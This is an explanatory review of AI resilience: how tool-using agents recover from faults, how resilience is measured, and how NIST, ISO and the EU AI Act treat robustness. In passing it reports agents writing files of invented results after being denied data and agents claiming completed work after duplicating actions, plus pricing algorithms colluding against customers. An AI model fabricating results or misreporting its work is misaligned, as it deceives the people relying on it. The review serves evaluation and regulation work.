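Seven models attempted ten groups of tasks, such as handling shop returns and airline bookings. Scores were lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations. The exception was a small gain on a group of only 50 tasks, which could be due to chance. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B on one group of retail tasks. Models that were excellent under normal conditions also did worse, with MiniMax-M2.5 falling from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom support.

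Chen and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B a structured memory of how its tools behave. It contains a map of which tools can replace which, some rules on when to retry, check or escalate, and an estimate for each pair of tool and error of how often tasks recover from it. If *s* of *n* affected tasks recovered, the estimate is

(*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

where *α* and *β* represent earlier experience. With both set to 1, three recoveries in ten tasks give an estimate of 33%. The software updates the estimates after each task, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The researchers also trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning to recover from faults. The table shows success rates on 402 retail tasks kept out of training, using the standard set of tools.

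| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With recovery training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The memory added 16.8 points, a little over a third of the points lost to the faults. Most of this gain seems to come from the map and the rules. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, these alone added 10.5 points, while the estimates from past runs added 1.7. Updating the estimates during use helped considerably once the rules were in place, but the updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether each task had succeeded. Agents in real use often have no such check.

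The memory also lowered success by 4.6 points on tasks where a tool returned a factual error. Advice about handling failures helps little when nothing appears to have failed. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on tasks that could no longer be completed, but they could not score it on them because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, do give that credit. They build each task as a graph of tool calls, so they know every valid way around a fault before the agent starts. They vary whether the fault is visible and whether it clears on a retry. The recovery rates below are averages over nine models that were warned about possible tool failures.

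| Fault | Clears on a retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong output | 28% | 18% |

Agents are evidently good at retrying after an error message but much worse at adapting or recovering in other ways. Larger models may not solve this soon. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

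Recovery also depends on how the software presents the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models identical advice in different parts of the conversation. With no advice, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases where the error could not be fixed. When the software deleted the failed call and attached the advice to the user's earlier request, the model stopped in 2% of cases. When the software kept the failed call and put the same advice in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. For most other models, results differed little between these two arrangements.

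On the tasks of Zhu and colleagues, the better arrangement raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones, but it had no measurable effect on the tasks from Kraishan's study. In a small test where a coding agent was refused access to some data, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with this arrangement. Without it, one model wrote a file of invented results in 33% of its runs and another did so in 50%.

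### Repeating an action that already happened

Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry should apply only to calls that are safe to repeat. Suppose an agent on the ward orders a dose of a drug and the request times out. The order may have failed, it may have gone through without a confirmation, or it may still be on its way. If the agent orders again, the patient could get two doses.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, and told them to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

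| What happened to the request | Tasks with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and arrived 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. This works when only the confirmation is missing, but it cannot detect a request that has not arrived yet. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem. To always complete the task within ten minutes when the original request is lost, an agent must resend the request within that time. If the original is instead delayed by an hour, the agent sees exactly the same things during those ten minutes, so it still resends the request and the action happens twice.

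Checking can even do harm. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-repeatable actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of the others. When they could not look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened.

An agent can prevent duplicate actions by attaching an *idempotency key* to a request. This is a label that lets the service carry out the action only once, however many copies of the request arrive. When every service accepted keys, the share of tasks with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Nearly all the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first attempt without a key. Waiting is a poor substitute unless delays have a known limit. When delays ranged up to two hours, even waiting an hour before checking avoided errors in only 84% of tasks. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had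 completed the work.

The agent must also reuse the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and the approximate time. A system that does this should store the key, because recalculating it a few minutes later could give a different one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that the smallest of three GPT-5.6 models used the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The two larger models always used the correct key. If software attached the key automatically, the model would not have to choose one.

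### How freely a system should adapt

Freezing a system in its approved form is also risky, because it was tested under conditions that may no longer hold. At the middle level of the test by Press and colleagues, the frozen model was right 17.3% of the time, while the model that adapted with regular resets was right 38.9% of the time. Some adaptations also cannot wait for approval, such as a robot changing its gait after losing a leg.

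The argument for limiting adaptation is that each update to a model's parameters produces an untested model. If the triage assistant adapts as Tent does and begins to collapse into a single class, that class is likely to be "stable", because most patients are stable. The danger flags would then disappear. An alarm based on how concentrated the predictions are might hardly react, since most of them were already "stable". Confidence checks would be no better, because Tent raises the model's confidence whether or not its answers are right.

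Collecting 100 new cases for a retest takes around 50 hours, because the hospital sees about two patients an hour in immediate danger. If the assistant updates itself every minute, it goes through 3,000 versions in that time. The hospital could check each version against stored cases in seconds, but those cases come from before the change. It can use them to detect whether an update has damaged an old ability, but not to confirm that the assistant now copes with the new conditions.

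*Rollback* restores an earlier tested version of the model and needs little more than a saved copy of the parameters and a rule for when to use it. But the restored model is suited to the old conditions, so if the change is lasting, rollback is only another fallback. Rollback also cannot undo actions the system has already taken, such as ordering a drug twice.

How freely a system may adapt should depend on what the adaptation changes and how much harm a mistake would do. Kumar and colleagues' robot keeps its parameters fixed, so engineers can test it in advance over a wide range of conditions and then let it adjust immediately within that range. Staff can read, correct or delete an agent's memory of its tools, but a change to that memory can alter behaviour as much as a change to parameters, so it also calls for new tests.

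For the triage assistant, the hospital could let the waiting-time forecasts adapt freely, since a bad forecast does little harm. The tested version could keep producing the danger flags while an adapted copy runs alongside it, without affecting any patient, until the copy passes the same tests on new cases. If the tested version falls below the 95% minimum before the copy passes, neither is fit for use, and the nurses need the paper protocol until one version is.

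## Measuring resilience

Whether the triage assistant is resilient depends on how its performance changes over time, so testers usually start by drawing a curve.

### The performance curve

A *performance curve* plots performance, *p*(*t*), against time. Testers usually scale it so that normal performance is 1 and a complete loss is 0. They can then read five quantities from it:

- The *depth of loss* is the distance from normal performance to the lowest point, 1 − min *p*(*t*).
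- The *time below the essential threshold* is the total time for which *p*(*t*) < *p*<sub>min</sub>.
- The *recovery time* runs from the start of the disturbance until performance returns to an acceptable level and stays there. A brief return followed by another drop does not count.
- The *final level* is the performance at the end of the test, which may be lower or higher than before.
- The *area lost*, ∫ (1 − *p*(*t*)) d*t*, adds up the shortfall over the whole test, so it reflects both depth and duration.

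All five depend on what the curve tracks. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications and sorted their measures into availability, productivity and quality. For the triage assistant, these could be whether it is running, how many patients it rates per hour, and what share of the patients in danger it flags. The bank's loan model kept scoring applications while its estimates drifted, so its curves for availability and productivity would show no drop.

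The choice of measure also matters outside computing. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) plots several curves for the near-collapse of the Oroville dam in 2017 and finds that the dam's resilience score depends on the timescale and on whether the curve tracks water storage or water release. The paper rejects such curves altogether because they leave out the improvised actions that saved the dam. That seems too strong, since a curve can still show how bad a disturbance was. But it cannot explain why performance held up, so a hospital with a good curve may not know whether its AI assistant or an alert nurse was responsible.

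### The area index

Bruneau and colleagues introduced the performance curve in 2003, in work on how communities withstand earthquakes. They measured the loss by the area between full performance and the curve. When performance drops suddenly and recovers steadily, this area is a triangle, and engineers still speak of the "resilience triangle". Dividing the area under the curve by the length of the test, *T*, gives a score between 0 and 1:

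*R* = (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *p*(*t*) d*t*

One measure of resilience is the average performance during the test. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) uses a more general version, which divides the area under the actual performance curve by the area under the curve expected without a disturbance. This helps when normal performance varies, for example between day and night.

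Suppose two systems face the same disturbance in a ten-minute test. System A's performance drops from 1.0 to 0.6 for four minutes and then climbs back evenly over another four. System B's performance drops to 0.2 for two minutes and then immediately returns to normal. The essential threshold is 0.5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Time below the essential threshold | 0 minutes | 2 minutes |
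| Time to full recovery | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Final level | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area lost | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Area index, *R* | 0.76 | 0.84 |

System A loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 at its lowest level and another 0.8 while it recovers, for a total of 2.4. System B loses only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in total, so it has the better index, even though only B loses its essential capability. The index counts one minute at 0.2 the same as two minutes at 0.6, which is reasonable for a sales forecast but not for a danger alarm.

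Yeligeti, Gils and Nowak (2025), in *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves*, argue that of two systems with the same average loss, the one with the deeper, shorter drop has done worse, particularly if it fell below a critical level. Their score combines the area, the lowest point, the time below a user-set critical level, and whether the system recovered. The score agreed with energy researchers' ranking of a set of invented curves. But it is zero for any system that has not fully recovered by the end of the test, so a triage assistant that settled permanently into a reduced but adequate state would score zero, although SP 800-39 requires only an effective posture.

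Other indices leave out depth entirely. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, multiply the degree of restoration by the share of the remaining mission left after recovery:

*ρ* = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *t*<sub>recovery</sub>/*t*<sub>remaining</sub>)

where *q* is the reliability still missing after the recovery. If systems A and B both recover fully and had ten minutes of their mission left when the disturbance began, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8. B would score the same if it had stopped completely for those two minutes.

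### Windows, weights and averages

The area index also depends on when the test starts and ends. If the test lasts an hour instead of ten minutes, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.97, so a supplier can make almost any system look resilient by adding undisturbed time to the test.

Strzoda and colleagues avoid this by measuring only from the start of the disturbance to full recovery. Over that window, A scores 0.70 and B only 0.20, which reverses their order. But this method can give a slower recovery a higher score. If B took another eight minutes to recover at a steady rate from 0.2, it would lose three times as much area, yet its score would rise to 0.52 because the average would include the higher values during the recovery. Scores are comparable only if every system has the same window, and testers should set that window before they see the results.

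Deciding where a disturbance begins and ends also takes some judgement. Strzoda and colleagues trained machine-learning models on simulated wireless network failures to label the stages of a curve, then tested them on simulated storms at an airport. On new network curves, the models identified normal operation and absorption almost perfectly but often mistook recovery for absorption. The best models still estimated the overall area measures with an average error below 1% for the networks and between 1.7% and 9.6% for the airport. Mistaking recovery for absorption had little effect on these estimates because moving the boundary between the two stages leaves the total area unchanged, but it would matter more when measuring how fast a system recovers.

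Composite scores need weights as well. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, describes a score that combines the losses during absorption and adaptation with the time to recovery. A simpler version for systems A and B could give weight *w* to the lowest level and 1 − *w* to the share of the ten minutes left after recovery. A then scores 0.6*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) and B scores 0.2*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), so A scores higher than B only if *w* is above 0.6. The curves don't determine the right weight, so whoever chooses it may also decide which system scores higher.

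Averaging several curves can hide a failure. Suppose a system drops to 0.2 for one minute in each of ten test runs, but in a different minute each time. In any minute, nine runs are at 1.0 and one is at 0.2, so the average curve is flat at 0.92. Every run falls below the essential threshold, but the average never comes near it. Poulin and Kane warn against condensing a set of curves into one "expected" curve. Testers can avoid the problem by calculating each run's time below the threshold before summarising the results.

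### Performance against severity

One curve describes one event, however well a tester measures it. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, argue that resilience is a capacity to deal with whatever happens, and that one curve shows only the part of this capacity that the event tested. A flood that stays below the top of a dike does not test the pumps behind the dike. Similarly, a triage assistant may cope with late blood results without using its fallback for missing vital signs. Halekotte and colleagues therefore recommend using several curves from different disturbances.

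A *stress-response curve* combines such tests by plotting performance against the severity of one kind of disturbance. If *G*(*λ*) is the performance at severity *λ*, the system's *stress capacity* is the highest severity at which it still meets the minimum, provided that it also does so at every lower one:

*λ*\* = max { *λ* : *G*(*λ*′) ≥ *G*<sub>min</sub> for all *λ*′ ≤ *λ* }

The condition on lower severities is needed because performance does not always fall steadily as a disturbance gets worse. Without it, a system that failed at medium severity but happened to pass at high severity would get credit for passing at high severity.

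In this invented example, a hospital compares two assistants by the share of patients in danger that each flags when some vital-sign readings are missing.

| Vital signs missing | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 55% |
| Second assistant | 97% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% |

With a minimum of 95%, the first assistant has a stress capacity of 30% and the second has a stress capacity of 10%. But the first is brittle in Woods's sense, because its performance collapses just beyond its limit. A hospital that often loses 40% of its readings and cannot switch to the paper protocol in time might be safer with the second. Seeing this requires the whole curve, because stress capacity does not measure how performance falls beyond the limit.

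Severity scales are rarely comparable between disturbances. People assign the levels, so "level 3" fog may not be as harmful as "level 3" sensor noise. In tests on corrupted pictures, Saxena and colleagues found that a mild blur can do more harm than severe darkening. Physical units, such as minutes of delay or the share of readings missing, let a buyer compare the test with the conditions they expect.

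### Equal success rates, unequal recoveries

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) applies several of these ideas to AI agents that control a body. It compares ten methods on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room. The researchers disturbed the tasks by changing the instructions, objects or physical conditions.

The paper's *recovery cost* measures the extra work an agent needs to get back on course. For each situation, the researchers first estimate the normal amount of planning, movement and risk from undisturbed runs. The cost is then

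*C* = (1/*W*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (Δ*τ*<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*\*<sub>*t*</sub>) *g*<sub>*t*</sub>

The sum covers the steps from when the agent leaves its normal course until it returns. *W* is the work that would normally have remained at the start of the disturbance, Δ*τ*<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is the time a step took relative to the normal time, and *g*<sub>*t*</sub> measures how far the agent's effort and risk exceeded normal. In successful runs, disturbances raised the average cost from 11.6 to 36.3, an increase that the success rate alone would not show.

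Reflexion and CoPAL show most clearly that methods with similar completion rates can have very different recovery costs. Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself lessons after a failed attempt, completed 56.3% of tasks. CoPAL, which corrects a robot's plan as it goes, completed 55.8%. Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3, 4.8 times CoPAL's 11.9. In a kitchen, the extra cost could mean more wandering, repeated grasps and risky movements around people. However, CoPAL took more simulation steps in total (4,846 vs. 4,390), so a method with a low recovery cost is not necessarily quick overall.

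ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, at 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of tasks. Buyers therefore need to see both recovery cost and completion rate.

Stress capacity, which the paper measures on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.21 for AgentEvolver to 0.85 for CoPAL. CycleVLA reached 0.72 although it completed only 22.2% of tasks, so a high stress capacity is evidently compatible with failing most of the time. The way the paper defines acceptable performance may contribute to this. It divides five results, including progress, recovery cost and safety violations, by their required levels, inverting the ratio where lower is better. It then averages the *K* worst ratios and subtracts 1:

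*M*(*λ*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*j*=1</sub><sup>*K*</sup> *r*<sub>(*j*)</sub>(*λ*) − 1

An agent is within its stress capacity as long as *M*(*λ*) is not negative. Suppose *K* is 2 and a robot commits twice the permitted number of safety violations, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If its next-worst ratio is 1.6, the average is 1.05 and the robot still passes. The paper uses an average because a strict minimum would be too rigid, but essential capabilities need a strict minimum.

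No method was best on every measure, and improving on one measure often meant doing worse on another. When the researchers modified an agent to lower its recovery cost, that cost fell from 59.1 to 33.7, but its completion score also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. When they modified it to cope with greater stress, its completion score rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but its recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. These results come from simulation, and the researchers leave testing on physical robots to future work.

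### Baselines that flatter weak systems

Measuring each system's performance as a share of its own normal level can make a poor system look good. Suppose one assistant normally flags 96% of patients in danger and flags 84% when blood results are missing. Another flags 60% normally and 57% without the results. The second looks more resilient because it keeps 95% of its normal performance, while the first keeps 87.5%. But without the results, the second misses 43 of every 100 patients in danger, compared with 16 for the first.

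A resilience score alone may not reveal poor everyday performance. For example, Poulin and Kane cite an analysis of road traffic in which Los Angeles had worse everyday delays than Jacksonville but coped better with disruption.

Ratios also become unstable when the baseline is small, because a system that goes from 2% to 4% under stress appears to have doubled its performance. Liu (2026) met this problem in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, a study of how well people cope when an AI adviser becomes unreliable. Liu excluded participants with a baseline below 30% from the scaled scores but reported the unscaled results for everyone. When a system must stay above an essential minimum, the unscaled results matter most because that minimum is usually an absolute level.

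### Weighing resilience against normal performance

A designer who can choose between settings needs some way to weigh normal performance against resilience. Moskalenko and colleagues give a formula from earlier work on systems with limited resources:

*g*\* = arg max<sub>*g*∈*G*</sub> { *η* *J̄*(*g*) + (1 − *η*) *R*(*g*) }

Here *g* is a combination of settings, *G* is the set of available combinations, *J̄* is performance under normal conditions and *R* is an overall index of resilience under disturbances. The weight *η* lies between 0 and 1.

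Suppose one version of the triage assistant scores 0.98 normally and 0.60 under disturbances, while another scores 0.92 and 0.80. Their combined scores are equal when *η* is about 0.77. Above that, the first version scores higher, and below it, the second does. If *η* is set to the share of time without disturbances and *R* is the area index, the sum is the assistant's average performance over all its working hours. But if disturbances take up 1% of the time, *η* is 0.99 and the first version scores well above the second, even if it loses its danger flags whenever laboratory results are late.

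Any faults in the index also affect the formula's results. With the area index, the formula could rank system B above system A. It is safer to reject every version that falls below an essential minimum in any disturbance it has to withstand, and use the formula only to choose among the rest.

### Telling a fault's effect from chance

An agent may take a different path each time it attempts a task, even if nothing goes wrong. In Kraishan's experiments with faulty tools, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The table shows how often runs with a fault matched a fault-free run.

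| Condition | Runs that matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly made a difference. A tester who expected every run to match a single clean run would have attributed a 40-point loss to timeouts. The actual difference was under four points and could have been due to chance.

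Small effects take many runs to detect. A tester would need about 4,000 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in success rate from 63% to 60%. Repeating a few tasks many times does not provide independent runs, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kraishan therefore calculated the margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

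The measure of success can also hide harm. Kraishan judged success by the final state of the simulated environment, such as which bookings existed. An agent that read a wrong price and repeated it to the user could leave that state unchanged and count as recovered. Each run also stopped after 15 tool calls, a limit that 27% of runs reached. An agent that would have recovered with more calls therefore counted as a failure.

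Many tests use another AI model to grade the results, which adds a source of error. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* has a language model rate each agent's progress and uses the ratings in its measure of how stable the agent's behaviour is. Kraishan checked a similar judge against a human using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the judge had to distinguish agents that ignored a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away, kappa was only 0.47. Kraishan therefore reduced the question to whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, which raised kappa to 0.69.

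Even an unbiased judge can distort a comparison. If it mislabels 14% of successes and 14% of failures, a true gap of 40 percentage points between two systems shrinks to about 29. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system's answers, perhaps because of their style, can create a gap where none exists. Ordinary code is usually a better judge when it can check the result, such as whether a file contains the right total.

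### What a credible claim must report

A resilience score of 0.84 means almost nothing by itself. Liu lists five things that should accompany any score: the function being protected, the baseline, the challenge, the period of observation, and measures of the process that help explain the result. Liu's list is for people who use AI, but it suits AI systems equally well. The table adapts and extends the list, using invented details for the triage assistant.

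| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Essential function and minimum | Flags at least 95% of patients in danger within two minutes, and no more than 30% of all patients |
| Normal performance | Flags 97% of patients in danger, with the range over 20 fault-free runs |
| Disturbances and severities | No blood results for one, two and four hours; 10% to 40% of vital signs missing; results from the wrong patient, with no error message |
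| Period of observation | From one hour before each fault until four hours after it ends |
| Results for each disturbance | Lowest level, time below the minimum, recovery time and final level, with margins of error |
| Process | How often the assistant noticed the fault, which reduced state it entered and how many patients it referred to nurses |
| Grading | Doctors' later diagnoses, or an AI judge with its rate of agreement with doctors |

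The report should include normal performance because some systems withstand faults by doing less useful work. Liu points out that people who reject all AI advice appear resilient to wrong advice but lose the benefit of correct advice. Similarly, an assistant that distrusted every blood result would be unaffected by wrong ones but would do worse on every ordinary night. The process measures show whether an assistant is keeping its error rate low by referring most patients to a nurse.

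A test also needs enough cases to show that the assistant meets the minimum. Suppose an assistant flags all 20 patients in danger during a test without blood results. An assistant that flags only 95% of such patients on average would do the same 36% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the minimum holds. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 59 such patients without a miss. If the hospital wants the minimum to apply separately to patients who need an interpreter, the test needs 59 patients in danger from that group as well.

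Developers who know the exact disturbances in advance can tune a system to pass those specific tests, for example by training a model on black pictures but not on frozen ones. A hospital could publish the types of fault it will test but keep some combinations and timings secret. It might delay the blood results and then freeze one vital sign while the assistant is changing state. Good results on the secret tests would be better evidence that the system can cope with faults in general, but the tests would still cover only faults that the hospital had thought of.

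## Resilience in standards and law

A hospital can ask a supplier how a triage assistant performs when blood results are missing. The law, technical standards and the supplier's contract with the hospital determine whether the supplier has to answer, or even run the test. Few of these texts mention essential capabilities, although NIST's definition of resilience in SP 800-39 depends on them.

### NIST's two descriptions of resilience

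NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists robustness with accuracy under "valid and reliable", and resilience under "secure and resilient". It uses the definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness, which describes a system that maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST also expects a robust system to minimise harm to people in an unexpected setting, which is close to what others call resilience.

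The framework describes a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or if it can maintain its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. It also describes resilience as the ability to "return to normal function" after an unexpected adverse event.

Suppose the laboratory stops offering one of its blood tests. One assistant keeps flagging patients in danger but never resumes its waiting-time forecasts, so it fits only the first description. Another produces no output for three hours and then returns to full service, so it fits only the second. The hospital would probably prefer the assistant that kept its danger flags, but neither description separates essential functions from the rest.

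NIST also treats resilience as part of security, which covers both protection against attacks and recovery from them. Its current projects also tend to focus on security. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience, updated in August 2026, lists guidelines for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, a testbed for finding vulnerabilities in models, and a catalogue of attacks. Accidental faults, such as a slipped sensor, get little attention in such work because they aren't attacks. A planned profile for critical infrastructure may help more, since it should let operators tell developers what they need from an AI system.

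The framework itself is under revision. In July 2026 NIST's website still described the new version as in progress.

### What the international standards add

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), a draft standard for systems of all kinds, quotes the resilience definition from TS 5723. That definition closely matches NIST's first description, except that NIST added "safely" to the requirement that a system degrade "gracefully". The addition matters when the lost functions protect people.

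The draft's own definition of resilience, the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", is shorter and more useful here. A note explains that the capability required under adversity can differ from the one required in normal operation, which leaves room for a lower minimum level. The draft also suggests that project planners define an acceptable recovery time and a "minimum acceptable capability", and that buyers agree with suppliers on acceptance criteria for performance under adversity. It leaves the figures to each project.

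The draft treats robustness as one means of achieving resilience, whereas NIST lists the two under separate headings. Definitions of robustness also differ. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites a technical report on neural networks, adopted in Europe, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under "any" circumstances. The definition in TS 5723 uses "a variety of" instead. No system could literally maintain performance under any circumstances, because some inputs no longer contain the information the system needs.

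Many people who have to apply these definitions cannot easily read them because ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, although their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, is free. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions as a result, which adds to the confusion over terms.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes resilience a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for emergency patient triage, hiring and credit scoring. The duty falls on the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system.

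The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A broad reading of "errors, faults or inconsistencies" would cover late blood results and misfiled records. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures, which can include staff procedures as well as software.

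An earlier draft of the Act, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required systems to "be resilient" to these problems, without the words "as possible". Nobody could have guaranteed resilience to every error. But the final wording has a weakness like that of the "attainable" safe stop for driverless cars, because a provider can argue that whatever resilience its system achieves is all that was possible. An authority could still object that the system lacks an "appropriate level" of robustness, though the Article doesn't define that either.

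A separate paragraph requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use or output. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as *data poisoning*, which corrupts the training data, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This duty is not qualified by "as possible", although the measures need only suit the circumstances and risks. The wording is therefore stricter about a blood result forged by an attacker than about one a technician filed under the wrong name, even if both do the same harm.

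Under Article 15, technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", is one way to achieve robustness. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system that detects an anomaly or leaves set boundaries. This suits systems that can stop safely, but a triage assistant may do less harm by continuing at a reduced level. Article 15 allows either approach.

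Commentators disagree about how much Article 15 demands. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets it as requiring safe recovery, fallbacks and ways to manage uncertainty. It recommends checking that a system has been stress-tested, monitored for changes in the data, and tested with deliberate faults in realistic conditions. These are sensible tests, but the Article mentions backup plans only as an option and does not require recovery from ordinary faults within any set time.

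*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Article into questions for providers, such as whether they have tested the system against outside errors, how the system detects such errors while running, and which faults could come from other companies' software. If the system relies on another company's general-purpose model, the provider should also consider what redundancy and contract terms would protect it. A provider would learn a lot about its system by answering these questions, but would still have to decide which answers were good enough.

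*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the Act treats robustness too narrowly, as resilience to technical faults. Its example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. Each algorithm could work exactly as designed and still contribute to this harm, so a backup copy would not help. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act mostly addresses feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later decisions. An agent can also get worse in other ways, such as by storing a bad rule about when to retry a tool.

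### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting general aims without metrics or acceptable thresholds. They argue that a robustness requirement means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which disturbances ("robustness to what").

A single threshold for overall accuracy would suit neither a filter that selects videos for children nor a system that looks for shoplifters. The filter needs high *precision*, meaning that few of the videos it selects are harmful, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. The shoplifting system needs high *recall*, meaning that it catches most of the thieves, which might justify more false alarms.

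The disturbances can differ just as much between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The kidney cancer study tested its network against six kinds of deliberate attack. The tuberculosis study trained its network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A network could pass either test and fail the other, so "robust medical imaging" would describe both poorly.

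They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with more detailed ones for each field. A public collection of recommended tests would help providers keep up with new methods. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with specialised ones only when strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and maintain, but the Centre also expects them to be clear enough to guide specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one set of standards can be both general and clear enough for specific uses.

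### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Article 15 does not apply yet. Most high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

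The new dates also exempt many existing systems. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares providers from redesigning products already on the market, but it may also discourage major improvements, such as a new fallback, that would bring the whole system under the Act.

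For some high-risk products, including machinery and cars, the EU puts AI requirements into product-specific laws instead of applying Article 15 directly. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers will look to *harmonised standards* for the details that Article 15 omits. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has officially listed it, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in areas that include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

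The original deadline for the standards was April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut for delayed standards. If a draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, it can skip the final vote, and any comments are left for the next version. This saves time but may leave known problems in the first version that providers use.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists a published European standard on quality management but no European standard on robustness, either published or in development. It lists an international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, but this covers only neural networks. In November 2025, Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness together as one planned part of a "trustworthiness framework", but they have since become separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness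 framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The draft cybersecurity standard, which covers attacks, is further along and entered its enquiry in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Providers may therefore get detailed guidance on forged inputs before guidance on missing ones. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guide with practical recommendations on robustness, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

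### When a financial service never stops

British financial regulators require firms to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the maximum disruption they can accept. Firms must also identify the people and technology behind each service and show that the service would stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and oversee outside suppliers. Both sets of rules cover AI that supports a financial service.

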